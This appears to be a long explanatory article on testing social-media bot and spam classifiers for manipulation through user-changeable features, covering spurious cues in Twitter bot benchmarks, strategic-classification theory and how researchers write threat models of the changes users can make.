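# Testing content-moderation classifiers for manipulation through features that users can change

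## What moderation classifiers decide and how users game them

Content moderation is how online platforms decide which accounts and posts may stay. Large platforms receive far more material than their staff could read, so they use machine learning for much of the first sorting. A moderation classifier is a model that flags or clears an account or a piece of content. A flag on an account often means that the model has classed it as a bot, an account run at least partly by a program. A flag on a post may mean spam, abuse or misinformation.

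Some users respond by changing the features that the classifier measures. A spammer, for example, might reword a message but still sell the same thing. Gaming here means changing features to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to track.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

An account classifier works from features, the recorded properties of an account. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) drew more than a thousand features from an account's friends, the content and sentiment of its tweets, its network and the timing of its activity. Much shorter lists are also common. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) used 20 features, including the account's age, its counts of tweets, replies and links, whether it has more than 1,000 followers, and whether it has more than a million.

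A content classifier takes a post as its input. It receives text as a sequence of words or word fragments, which it converts into numbers. It receives an image as pixel values, and audio as either the sound signal or a transcript of the speech. Platforms can also combine these inputs with features of the account that posted.

A moderation classifier usually outputs a score, and the platform flags posts or accounts that score above a threshold it sets. The platform may then remove them or send them to a human reviewer. Outsiders know little about how this works because platforms keep their removal systems secret. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from classifiers that researchers built themselves, using data they collected.

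A false positive is a genuine account or harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a bot or rule-breaking post that it clears. Accuracy is the share of all cases the classifier gets right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of bots and humans it gets right, so guessing scores about 0.5 even when one group is much larger. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case, such as a bot, above a random negative one, such as a human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

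### Changeable features and spurious features

A feature is changeable if users can alter its value themselves. It is spurious if it correlates in the data with the true label (here, whether the account really is a bot) but can change while that label stays the same. A feature can have either property without the other, though the two are easily confused.

| | Spurious | Not spurious |
|---|---|---|
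| **Changeable** | The tone of the posts. A bot that turns from angry to cheerful is still a bot. | Whether a program sends the posts. An owner who switches it off and posts by hand no longer runs a bot. |
| **Fixed** | The date the account was created. The bots in a dataset may happen to be newer, but a bot can have any creation date. | The platform's log of what sent the earlier posts. The owner cannot rewrite it, and a different log would mean a different answer to whether the account has been a bot. |

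Gaming belongs in the top left cell. Changes in the top right cell are ones the platform wants, and telling them apart from gaming requires a causal judgement about what makes an account a bot. A classifier that relies on features in the bottom left cell does a different kind of harm, because it may flag a genuine person for having joined in the wrong month, which that person cannot change.

*Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) argues that content moderation models should give predictions that users cannot change, so that malicious users cannot evade moderation. Taken literally, that would also keep a reformed spammer flagged permanently. The paper also describes the threat more narrowly, as people getting the output they want by changing spurious features. Preventing that kind of manipulation seems a better goal.

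Whether users can change a feature also depends on money, patience and the platform's rules. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, treats text as easy to change and account age as expensive to change, since a bot operator cannot edit the creation date and would have to buy an old account on a grey market. Cheon and colleagues mark account age as changeable and follower counts as fixed, but vendors sell fake followers, and two datasets used in bot research consist of accounts bought from them. Bots can also manipulate network features. Xu, Hu and colleagues, in *TRUST*, describe bots that deliberately interact with legitimate users, which misleads detectors that classify an account by its connections.

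### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal gaming

Developers normally train the classifier on part of their labelled data and measure its accuracy on the held-out remainder. A good score is evidence that the model works on new cases that resemble the old ones. But the users in the held-out data had not reacted to the classifier, because their posts and profiles date from before it made any decision about them.

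Suppose the held-out data contain 1,000 spam accounts and the classifier flags 950, a false negative rate of 5%. Suppose 600 of those flags depend on how many hashtags the accounts use. If the owners of those 600 accounts use fewer hashtags but keep spamming, the classifier catches only 350 accounts and the false negative rate rises to 65%. The rate measured on the held-out data would still be 5%, even with more data of the same kind.

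Cheon and colleagues measured this gap on a set of Twitter accounts. They trained 901 models and picked the one with the best AUC on validation data. Its AUC on the test data was 0.763, which did not show that 60.0% of its bot flags were gameable. They counted a flag as gameable if at least 5% of randomly drawn changes open to the account would have removed it.

*Don't @ Me*, a 2018 security paper, includes a case study of how a network of at least 15,000 bots spreading a cryptocurrency scam changed over time to evade detection.

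### How spurious features get into a detector

Bot detectors come to rely on irrelevant cues by accident, usually because of their training data. Twitter bot detection is the best-documented case. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven public benchmarks, which are collections of accounts labeled as human or bot that researchers use to train and compare detectors. Published models, some of them deep neural networks, had reached nearly perfect scores on several of these benchmarks.

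The team tried to match those scores with simple decision trees, which sort cases by a chain of yes/no questions. They limited each chain to four questions and, where several trees did about equally well, reported the shortest. They could compare the simple tree with the best published model on ten of the benchmarks. The tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of that model's on seven of the ten, and within ten points on nine.

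They then tested whether the signal in these datasets carried over to other accounts. They trained random forests, larger models that combine many trees, on all the benchmarks but one and tested them on the one left out. The last column of the table gives the results for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions in the longest chain | Accuracy of the simple tree | Points below the best published model | Balanced accuracy of a forest trained on the other benchmarks |
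|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.84 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.57 |
| Gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 9 | 0.52 |
| RTbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 22 | 0.53 |

Most of the figures in the last column are barely better than guessing. Cresci-2017 is an exception, which Hays and colleagues attribute to shared data and similar collection methods. If bots were easy to recognise, a rule that worked on one dataset should also have worked on the others.

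The questions in the trees reflect how each dataset was collected. On Cresci-2017, asking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" nearly separated humans from bots. The human accounts came from an earlier project on using Twitter to sense natural disasters, so all of them had. On Caverlee-2011, an important question was when the account was created. The collectors gathered spam accounts over about eight months from December 2009, and very few of the bots had been created more than a month before collection began, possibly because active spam accounts don't last long on the platform. On TwiBot-20, a single question about the verified badge was enough. The collectors had started from well-known verified users, worked outwards through their connections, and automatically labelled every verified account human.

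All three features are spurious, but they differ in how far a user could exploit them. Users can tweet any word they like but can't change the date on which an existing account was created. The platform used to decide who got the badge, and Katyal now counts paid verification among the developments that have shifted the relative cost of different attacks. A business decision can therefore make a feature changeable even if the classifier stays the same.

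### The dispute over the benchmarks, and later evidence

Some of the makers of these datasets objected in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023). They agree that the simple trees exploit spurious correlations and that the datasets are biased to a certain extent. But they call the method information leakage, meaning that the trees use facts about the data collection that a detector would not have when classifying an unknown bot. They therefore see the trees' success as weak evidence about more sophisticated detectors, which they think probably generalise better. They also doubt that anyone could build an unbiased dataset, because bots come in networks that share a single operator's habits, and because nobody can draw a random sample of bots that their operators are trying to hide.

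The leakage charge seems too strong. An ordinary detector has access to tweeted words, creation dates and badges, and Hays and colleagues report that they looked into the "earthquake" accounts only after training the tree. The other objection is stronger, since a short rule can succeed on a dataset even if a neural network trained on the same data relies on a different cue.

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, tested how more complex detectors perform when such a cue is present. They arranged the training data so that a superficial property of the text, such as its sentiment or topic, matched the label, with cheerful bots and angry humans, for instance. They then tested the detectors on accounts where the match was reversed or absent. Accuracy was 32% lower on average than when the same detectors were trained on balanced data. In the worst case, the accuracy of a text-based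 detector on TwiBot-20 fell from 0.68 to 0.05, far below chance, because it had learned little besides sentiment. The researchers planted these correlations at full strength, so the results don't estimate how badly existing detectors perform, but they do show that complexity doesn't protect a model from a spurious cue in its training data. *Truth over Tricks*, a 2025 evaluation of seven detectors on 14 benchmarks, found a similar weakness in misinformation detectors.

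Poor transfer between datasets can be partly fixed. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023 (a collection of bots that run on large language models). They measured performance by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives bots and humans equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Four traditional models that used only profile data, including a random forest and a decision tree, scored between 23 and 36 on Fox-2023. A simple neural network that also used only profile data averaged 52, but its scores varied widely from run to run. A method designed to ignore the quirks of individual datasets scored 94 on Fox-2023 and 77 on TwiBot-20. This is progress on generalisation, but the accounts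 in the newer datasets had not reacted to the new detector.

The available data has improved less. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) describes how TwiBot-22, a newer benchmark with a million users, combines hand-written rules with seven existing feature-based classifiers to produce its labels. Those labels are reportedly more accurate than TwiBot-20's, but they could reflect any spurious cue that the seven classifiers share. The old benchmarks also remain in use. La Gatta et al. (2026) trained the detectors in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* on TwiBot-20, Cresci-2017 and Caverlee-2011.

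A few studies have simulated gaming more closely by altering the bots without changing the detector. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) used language models to manipulate bot accounts from TwiBot-20, and two existing detectors lost 10.9% and 7.7% of their accuracy on average. Katyal adjusted the links, hashtags, mentions and capitals in bots' tweets to match human habits. The AUC of a text-based classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while that of a classifier based on account history hardly changed. In a harsher test, Katyal shifted the text features directly towards human values, and the text classifier's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance. *CSC* (2026) gave bots in TwiBot-22 matched human text, left everything else unchanged, and also found that text was a strong but fragile signal.

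Katyal recommends that platforms rely on account history, but the evidence for this is limited. Katyal's account-history classifier reached an AUC of 0.977 on only 2,432 accounts. Among those accounts, 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots had a verified badge, much the same imbalance that made a single question so effective on TwiBot-20. The classifier's performance held steady under rewriting because the test changed only text, which the classifier did not use. The experiment did not test what would happen if an operator bought aged accounts.

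Each of these results depends on which changes the researchers chose to try. A platform needs to know, for each case its classifier flags, whether the user could clear it with any of the changes they are able to make.

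## Theory: how users respond to a classifier

One approach to that problem is to assume that users will make any change that is worth the effort or money to them, and then ask which rule the platform should choose. This is the subject of strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory. Most work in the field builds on a model that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced in *Strategic Classification* (2015).

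### The two-step game

The platform first publishes a classifier, and each user then decides whether to change their features. Let c(x, y) be the cost of changing features x into features y. A flagged user finds the y with the lowest c(x, y) among those the classifier would clear, and changes to it if c(x, y) is less than the value they place on being cleared. All other users keep their original features. The platform wants its decisions after these changes to be correct for users' original features, so the model treats every change as gaming.

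Take a platform that clears accounts with at least 50 posts. Suppose this rule would be perfect if nobody reacted to it, because every genuine account has 50 posts or more and every spam account has fewer. An extra post costs the owner $0.10 and a clearance is worth $2. An owner who is 20 posts short would then spend exactly $2 to catch up. Assume that owners who would only break even go ahead. (Hardt and colleagues assume they stay put, which would shift some of the figures below by one post.)

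Spam accounts with 30 to 49 posts now add enough posts to pass the classifier. To keep them out, the platform has to raise the threshold to 70 posts. An account with 49 posts would then need 21 more, which would cost $2.10, more than it would gain by passing.

| Posts required | Spam accounts that get through | Genuine accounts that must add posts | Most that any genuine owner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
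| 50 | Those starting with 30 to 49 posts | None | Nothing |
| 60 | Those starting with 40 to 49 posts | Those starting with 50 to 59 posts | $1.00 |
| 70 | None | Those starting with 50 to 69 posts | $2.00 |

With the threshold at 70 posts, every decision is correct again, but only because genuine owners with 50 to 69 posts have paid for extra posts they had no other reason to write. If those accounts are spread evenly over the range, their owners spend an average of $1.05 each. Any of these owners who doesn't notice the new rule gets flagged.

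With many features the problem can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They give an efficient method for costs of the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where x is the account's original features and y is its features after the change. As in the post-count example, the best rule then scores each account, here by c₂, and sets the threshold high enough to allow for gaming. The labelled data determine only the threshold. The assumed costs determine how much each feature counts, so a mistake about costs leads to wrong weights in the classifier.

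Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set values for how much a spammer would lose by each change. Removing a link had a high value, since the link is often the point of the message, and adding words had a low one. They call the exact values "rather arbitrary", so they had the simulated spammers respond according to different values from the ones the method assumed. The method still beat a standard classifier once there was even a modest amount of gaming. However, no real spammer saw either classifier.

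### The cost to honest users

What genuine owners spent in the example is a case of what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. It is the least that a user who deserves a clearance would have to spend to get one, averaged over all such users. They prove that if a platform makes its classifier more accurate against gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming, the social burden must rise.

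The proof first shows that any classifier is equivalent to one that clears users whose probability of being genuine is above some threshold. Raising this threshold makes decisions more accurate up to a point, and it never reduces the effort users need to be cleared. A platform can therefore choose anywhere between the two extremes, which in the example are bars of 50 and 70. Milli and colleagues think the right choice will often be in between, where the platform tolerates some gaming to spare honest users some of that effort.

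The burden can also fall unevenly. If one group pays κ times as much as another for the same change, and their deserving members are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the burden of the group that pays less, so it grows as the bar rises. Suppose a post costs some genuine owners $0.20 because they have less time. At a bar of 70, those with 50 to 59 posts would have to spend more than a clearance is worth, so they stay flagged. Under a technical condition on costs, the gap also grows with the bar if the deserving members of one group start with less favorable features. Milli and colleagues found such a difference in 301,536 US credit scores: black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did.

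These results assume there is a true label that determines who should be cleared. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) argues that user posts have no such ground truth and proposes that platforms maximise a measure of social welfare instead. This objection is stronger for disputed political claims than for bots, because whether a program runs an account is a matter of fact.

### Gaming and improvement

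The example also assumed that a spam account is still a spam account after 20 more posts. But some changes alter the true label, as when a bot's owner switches off the program. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a change improvement, rather than gaming, if it causes a better true label. They say a classifier encourages improvement if the average true label is higher after users respond to it than before. Because this is an average, a classifier could pass even if most of the users who respond to it are gaming, so a platform would also need their version of the test for users with particular features.

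Their main theorem is that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that encourage improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose a platform had a method that took any label, along with how hard each feature is to change, and either returned such a classifier or reported that none exists. If features A and B were correlated and the platform wanted to know which causes the other, it could treat B as the label and specify that A is the only feature easy enough for users to change. If A causes B, some classifier will get users to improve B by changing A. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, and the method will report that no such classifier exists. The platform could repeat this for every linked pair to learn the direction of each link. The argument assumes that users can always improve an effect by changing its cause in the right way.

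Past data generally can't show which way the causation runs. Accounts that post many links might often be spam accounts, but the records would look much the same whether heavy linking drew people into spamming or spammers just needed links. Miller and colleagues say the problem is not hopeless. A platform can run experiments, or it can assume part of the causal structure, as later work summarised in *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) does.

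One option is to use only features that cause the label. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove that such a classifier has the lowest possible error once users have adapted enough, provided that the noise in the data stays within certain bounds. They also find that it can align the long-term interests of institutions and users, although they tested this only on synthetic data. But a classifier can also encourage improvement without using any causes. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier uses only an effect of the label, and users improve anyway because changing the cause as well is easier than faking the effect alone. A bot owner might likewise find it easier to post by hand than to imitate human timing. Whether users game a feature therefore depends on how hard it is to fake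 compared with making a real change, as well as on whether it causes the label.

### Predictions that ignore a spurious property

A platform could set a narrower goal and require that one spurious property, such as the tone of a post, make no difference to the decision. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define this requirement formally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be the property, and let X(z) be the post as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with everything else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. If a classifier meets this condition for tone, nobody can clear a flagged post by changing only its tone.

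Ordinary data can't confirm that a classifier meets the condition, because each post exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that the predictions of any invariant classifier must show. Which pattern applies depends on how the data arose:

- **The label shapes the text.** Being a bot, for instance, influences what an account posts. The classifier's output must then be unrelated to tone among the bots, and also unrelated to tone among the humans.
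- **The text shapes the label, and a hidden common cause links tone to the label.** Raters might read posts and decide which are abusive, while the topic affects both the tone and their verdicts. The output must then be unrelated to tone across all the posts together.
- **The text shapes the label, and the way the data were collected links tone to the label.** If that link is purely spurious, the output must be unrelated to tone within each label.

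To use the result, a platform needs data that record the property or a good stand-in for it. It also needs to know which of these situations it is in, which depends on the dataset's history, as with the word "earthquake" in Cresci-2017. Even then, the test can show only that a classifier is not invariant, by finding that it lacks the right pattern. A classifier that shows the pattern may still react to tone in individual posts.

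Veitch and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon clothing reviews, using BERT, a language model that they trained to predict the star rating. They attached an artificial marker to the words "the" and "a" so that it correlated with the rating, then switched the marker and counted how often the prediction changed. Training with the correct pattern reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, while the wrong pattern got it no lower than 2.8% and badly damaged accuracy when applied strongly enough. In another test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, and a model trained with the wrong pattern was more sensitive to the swap than one trained with no correction.

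### Keeping the rule secret

Hardt and colleagues doubt that hiding a classifier will keep users from gaming it for long, since rules leak and outsiders can learn them from the decisions. Milli and colleagues give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study users who have to guess the rule from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as the platform's error rate when users respond to their guesses, minus its error rate when users respond to the actual rule. They prove that keeping the rule secret, rather than publishing it, can only change a user's result from cleared to flagged. Secrecy therefore makes the platform more accurate if most of the users whose results change are spammers, and less accurate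 if most are genuine.

In the post-count example, secrecy hurts a platform that has adjusted its rule for gaming and helps one that has not. Suppose the platform has raised the bar to 70 posts and hides it. A genuine owner with 55 posts who guesses that the bar is 65 will stop five posts short, and one who guesses 80 will give up because 25 more posts would cost $2.50. Spam accounts could not afford to reach 70 even if they knew the bar, so the platform gains nothing from hiding it. Now suppose the platform has left the bar at 50. Genuine accounts already pass, and the only owners who gain from knowing the bar are spammers with 30 to 49 posts, so hiding it will keep some of them out.

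More generally, Ghalme and colleagues show that keeping a rule secret always raises its error rate if secrecy changes the results of a large enough share of users, namely more than twice the error rate the rule would have if it were public. They also simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, about half of the deserving applicants who would have been approved under a public rule were rejected.

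The harm arises because the platform does not know what users will guess. If it could predict their guesses, it could allow for them when choosing the rule, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that it could then learn a good classifier in much the usual way. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) takes a step towards predicting these guesses by modelling users who are unsure which classifier they face and will make extra effort to be safe. In moderation, it also matters that someone who runs thousands of bots sees thousands of decisions, and so can learn the rule faster than an ordinary user, who may see only one. This is a reason to doubt secrecy as a defence, apart from any legal duty to disclose the rule.

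### Senders who change the form of a message

When a classifier judges content, users can also respond by saying the same thing in another form. In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) study a moderator who can block, flag or alter messages when both the sender and the reader may adapt. They prove that a moderation policy is certain to change what readers do only if some of the information that would have got through without moderation cannot be recovered from any message the senders could send instead. A policy that blocks the plain version of some forbidden instructions but passes a disguised version that readers can decode offers no such guarantee.

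This standard is demanding because a classifier gets no credit for making evasion less worthwhile. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a sender won't disguise a message if doing so would lose them more than getting it through would gain, so the deterrent works as well as a block. A filter that forces spammers into wording that few customers understand could put most of them out of business and still fail Kominers and Shapiro's test. Their result is most useful as a warning about testing. Showing that a classifier catches one form of a message is little evidence that it will stop a sender who can use other forms.

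### What the theory leaves open

All the results about strategic users assume how much effort or money users need to change their features, and none of the studies measured it. Hardt and colleagues chose the amounts by hand, and Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed amount for each point on a credit score. Milli and colleagues also think it unlikely that real people respond optimally. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) described the field as mostly theoretical, and even the experiments on real records simulated how people would react. So we can't learn from the theory which features spammers actually change or how much effort or money they spend doing it.

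The theory also can't determine whether a particular model is gameable. In the worked example, a single number described the whole classifier, so it was easy to see which accounts were within reach of it. A trained model with 20 features may clear one account after a small change but keep flagging a similar account whatever its owner does. Attacks that search for easy changes do examine particular models, but the researcher still has to specify how hard each change is for users. To find out which flags a given model would drop, someone has to list the changes each user could make and run the model on the changed accounts.

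## Threat models: writing down the changes a user can make

A threat model describes what an adversary wants, knows and can do. In a test for manipulation, the adversary wants the classifier to clear a flagged account or post. What the adversary knows matters less, because the tester is looking for changes that would work, whether or not a particular user would think of them. The tester spends most of the effort writing down what users can do, precisely enough for a computer to check.

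### Actions, downstream effects and reachable sets

Suppose a classifier represents each account as a list of d numerical features, x = (x₁, …, x_d). An action a = (a₁, …, a_d) specifies how much the user changes each feature. The action set A(x) contains every action open to a user who starts at x, including doing nothing. In practice, testers write A(x) as a list of constraints on a.

Some changes follow from an action even though the user did not make them directly. Cheon and colleagues call these downstream effects. They write them as ε, which they draw from a probability distribution that can depend on both x and a. The action set and these distributions together form the interaction model. The user ends up at

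x′ = x + a + ε

and the reachable set contains every x′ that can arise in this way.

Suppose an account has 40 posts and 5 links, and its owner adds 10 posts. The action is a = (10, 0). If each new post has a 30% chance of containing a link, then ε = (0, k), where k is 3 on average, and the account ends up with 50 posts and 5 + k links. If every new post contains exactly one link, k is always 10. Kothari and colleagues handle only certain effects, such as this one. They can write these effects as constraints on a, so their reachable set is {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}.

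On social networks, the effects of a user's actions are often uncertain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, note that spammers follow many people in the hope that some will follow them back. Account owners can't set their own follower counts, but they can follow 1,000 people and gain an unknown number of followers.

### Types of constraint

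The table gives a moderation example of each main type. A prime marks the value of a feature after the change.

| Constraint | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The log of what sent the earlier posts cannot change. | a = 0 |
| One-way feature | The account's age can only rise. | a ≥ 0 |
| Whole numbers and bounds | The number of posts, n, is a whole number up to 35,000. | n′ ∈ {0, 1, …, 35,000} |
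| One-hot encoding | An account is exactly one of personal (u), business (v) or news (w). | u′, v′, w′ ∈ {0, 1} and u′ + v′ + w′ = 1 |
| Threshold encoding | An account that is at least 365 days old (t) is also at least 180 days old (s). | s′, t′ ∈ {0, 1} and t′ ≤ s′ |
| If-then rule | If an account has never posted (p = 0), its number of posts is zero. | p′ ∈ {0, 1} and n′ ≤ 35,000 × p′ |
| Linked features | Each new post adds at most one link. | 0 ≤ a(links) ≤ a(posts) |

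One-hot and threshold encodings exist because many classifiers work better with several yes/no features than with one category or one large number. For account age, Cheon and colleagues use thresholds at 180, 365, 730 and 1,825 days. A 400-day-old account has the code 1100 because it has passed only the first two thresholds. Only five codes are possible: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. To record the direction in which a feature can change, the tester makes a grid that marks which codes a user can reach from each starting code. If age can only rise, an account at 1100 can stay there or move to 1110 or 1111.

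When p′ is 0, the right-hand side of the if-then formula is 0, so the account can't have any posts. When p′ is 1, the formula only repeats the upper bound. To also require at least one post when p′ is 1, a tester has to add p′ ≤ n′. These formulas are easy to get wrong. Kothari and colleagues give an example about employment and weekly working hours with the two sides reversed, which would let a person without a job work all 168 hours of the week.

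### Why constraints that tie features together matter most

The first three constraints in the table each apply to one feature at a time. The others apply to several at once, and leaving them out can completely change a test's result. Kothari and colleagues showed this with credit applications, where the worry is that some applicants can do nothing to get approved, the reverse of gaming. They tested a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features, on home equity loan applications. Of the applicants the model rejected, 22.2% had no way to get approved. When the researchers enforced only one-way and whole-number constraints, about 1% seemed to have none.

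The same mistake in a moderation test would make secure flags look gameable. Dropping a constraint can only add to the points that the test treats as reachable, and the classifier may clear one that is actually impossible. Leaving out a downstream effect can cause errors in both directions. If every post a spammer makes contains a link, a test that adds posts without adding links will check accounts that can't exist and miss the ones that can.

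These constraints are also the hardest to enforce, because a program can't check them one feature at a time. Many methods for finding changes move features in small steps, which doesn't work when a feature can only be 0 or 1. A program can instead make changes at random and discard the impossible ones, but this soon becomes wasteful. If it sets the four age thresholds at random, it gets a valid age 5 times out of 16. With three such groups of features, all three would be valid only about 3% of the time.

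Cheon and colleagues reduce the waste by splitting the features into groups that share no constraints or downstream effects. They draw a change for each group separately, check it against that group's constraints and redraw only that group if the check fails. Kothari and colleagues use the same kind of split to list reachable points. Splitting helps least when a classifier has many features that all depend on each other.

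### A toy account

Later sections use the following example. Suppose a classifier uses three yes/no features: whether an account is at least a year old, has posted, and has a photo. It clears an account if at least two of the answers are yes. A spammer's new account has no posts or photo, so it starts at (0, 0, 0) and the classifier flags it.

The owner can add posts and a photo but, assuming they won't wait a year, can't change the account's age. The reachable set therefore has four points: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The classifier clears only the last, so the owner can get through by adding both posts and a photo.

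Now suppose the owner can also buy an account that is more than a year old. All eight combinations are then reachable.

| Old, posted, photo | Decision | Reachable without buying an account? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Flagged | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | Flagged | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | Flagged | Yes |
| (0, 1, 1) | Cleared | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | Flagged | No |
| (1, 1, 0) | Cleared | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | Cleared | No |
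| (1, 1, 1) | Cleared | No |

The same classifier now clears four of the eight reachable points, up from one of four. If it had required all three features, the owner could have passed only by buying an account.

### The interaction model for the twitterbot data

The finding that 60.0% of a classifier's bot flags were gameable depends on the interaction model that Cheon and colleagues wrote for their twitterbot dataset, which covers 3,431 Twitter accounts from the Gilani-2017 benchmark. They say the model includes only changes that users can make themselves. The table compares the model's rules for all 20 features with what an account's owner could plausibly do.

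| Features | Changes in the model | What an owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four follower thresholds, from 1,000 to 10 million | None | Buy followers, or follow people who may follow back |
| Numbers of tweets, retweets and replies | Can only rise, to at most 35,000, 3,000 and 6,991 | Post more, or delete old posts |
| Three flags for having no tweets, no retweets and no replies | Can only switch off | Switch them off by posting |
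| Number of links | Changes only when the number of tweets does | Decide whether each new tweet has a link |
| Four account-age thresholds | Each can switch on or off separately | Wait, or buy an older account |
| Ratio of followers to accounts followed | Can only fall | Lower it by following more accounts, or raise it by unfollowing some |
| Four posting sources: web, mobile, app and news | None | Start posting from another source |

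**Account age.** The most serious problem is with the age thresholds. Cheon and colleagues use these features as their example in an appendix on writing constraints, where they state that age can only rise. But their table for the twitterbot data gives the thresholds no direction and no joint constraint, and puts each one in its own group. This would let a 400-day-old account move to any of 16 combinations of threshold values, when only three are possible. Two of the others would make the account younger, and the remaining 11 match no possible age, such as at least 1,825 days but less than 180.

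If the experiment followed the table, many of the changes it tested were impossible. This could have made the gameable share too high, because the classifier may clear some impossible accounts, or too low, because impossible accounts take up draws that would otherwise have gone to possible ones.

Cheon and colleagues describe the connection between tweets and links in three ways. In one appendix, each new tweet adds at most one link, and in another, at least one. In a table in the main text, the number of links is a random effect of the number of tweets.

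Assuming that each new tweet adds at most one link, rather than at least one, can change whether a user is able to evade a flag. Suppose a classifier clears accounts with at least 200 tweets and fewer than 50 links, and a flagged account has 100 tweets and 10 links. If each new tweet adds at most one link, the owner can post 100 tweets without links and pass. If each adds at least one, those 100 tweets bring the account to 110 links or more and it stays flagged. "At most" is closer to reality because owners choose whether to include a link, although one tweet can contain several.

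The joint rules require an account whose "no tweets" flag is off to have more than one tweet, which excludes accounts with exactly one. They also allow an account to have 500 tweets while the flag is on, although the main text describes a rule against this. The rules for retweets and replies have the same form and problems.

**Followers and the follower ratio.** Holding follower counts constant leaves out bought followers and the follow-back tactic that Chen and colleagues describe. They also treat following many accounts as a sign of spam, so a bot's owner would probably want to unfollow people, which costs nothing and raises the ratio. Oddly, the interaction model rules this out by allowing the ratio only to fall.

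**Upper bounds.** An account with 100 tweets can add up to 34,900 more, and the threat model sets no penalty for adding them. If a test drew the number of new tweets uniformly at random from that range, about 97% of the draws would add more than 1,000. Few owners would post that many by hand, but a program easily could.

Some of these may be mistakes in the write-up and not in the code. Cheon and colleagues also recommend repeating a test under several plausible interaction models because people may disagree about the right one. But a reader trying to reproduce the 60.0% figure would first have to choose between contradictory rules.

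### What other studies assume about Twitter accounts

Other researchers have made quite different assumptions, even about the same accounts. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) also used the Gilani data in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, which studies attacks on classifiers that take tables of features as input. Their adversary can change an account's age, likes and retweets by buying accounts and interactions on darknet markets. The paper bases the cost of each change on estimated darknet prices. The adversary can't change the number of followers, which the paper uses to measure the account's value.

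They treat all the changeable features as independent, which doesn't fit well with buying accounts. Someone who buys a five-year-old account also gets its followers, old tweets and posting history. A purchase therefore changes nearly every feature at once, and its effect depends on which accounts are for sale. To model it properly, a tester would need a list of those accounts and their features.

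Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring how much such changes cost. They analysed 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Sellers asked more for accounts with more followers. The average asking price was $1,598.09 for accounts with names of at most four characters and $298.40 for those with longer names. These prices date from 2021 or earlier, so they may be a poor guide to what operators pay now.

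They used these prices and their knowledge of spam to divide 15 features into low-cost and high-cost ones. Eight were low-cost:

- the length of the account's name, as long as it has at least five characters
- the length of the profile description
- the total number of tweets and the number per day
- two measures of how often tweets contain links
- two measures of how often they mention other users

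Followers and account age were both high-cost. So was the number of accounts followed, although anyone can unfollow people for free.

In one test, Chen and colleagues let the adversary change any one low-cost feature but not several. This excludes ordinary behaviour such as posting more tweets, which normally raises both an account's total and its daily rate. Another of their tests partly deals with this by pairing related features and covering changes to both.

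*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) uses a different set of rules for a dataset of the same name. The dataset's features include thresholds for the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the paper treats all of them as unchangeable.

| Study | Account age | Followers | Other features users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheon and colleagues | Changeable | Fixed | Tweets, retweets, replies, and the follower ratio (downwards only) |
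| *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* | Changeable | Ratio fixed | Replies, likes, retweets |
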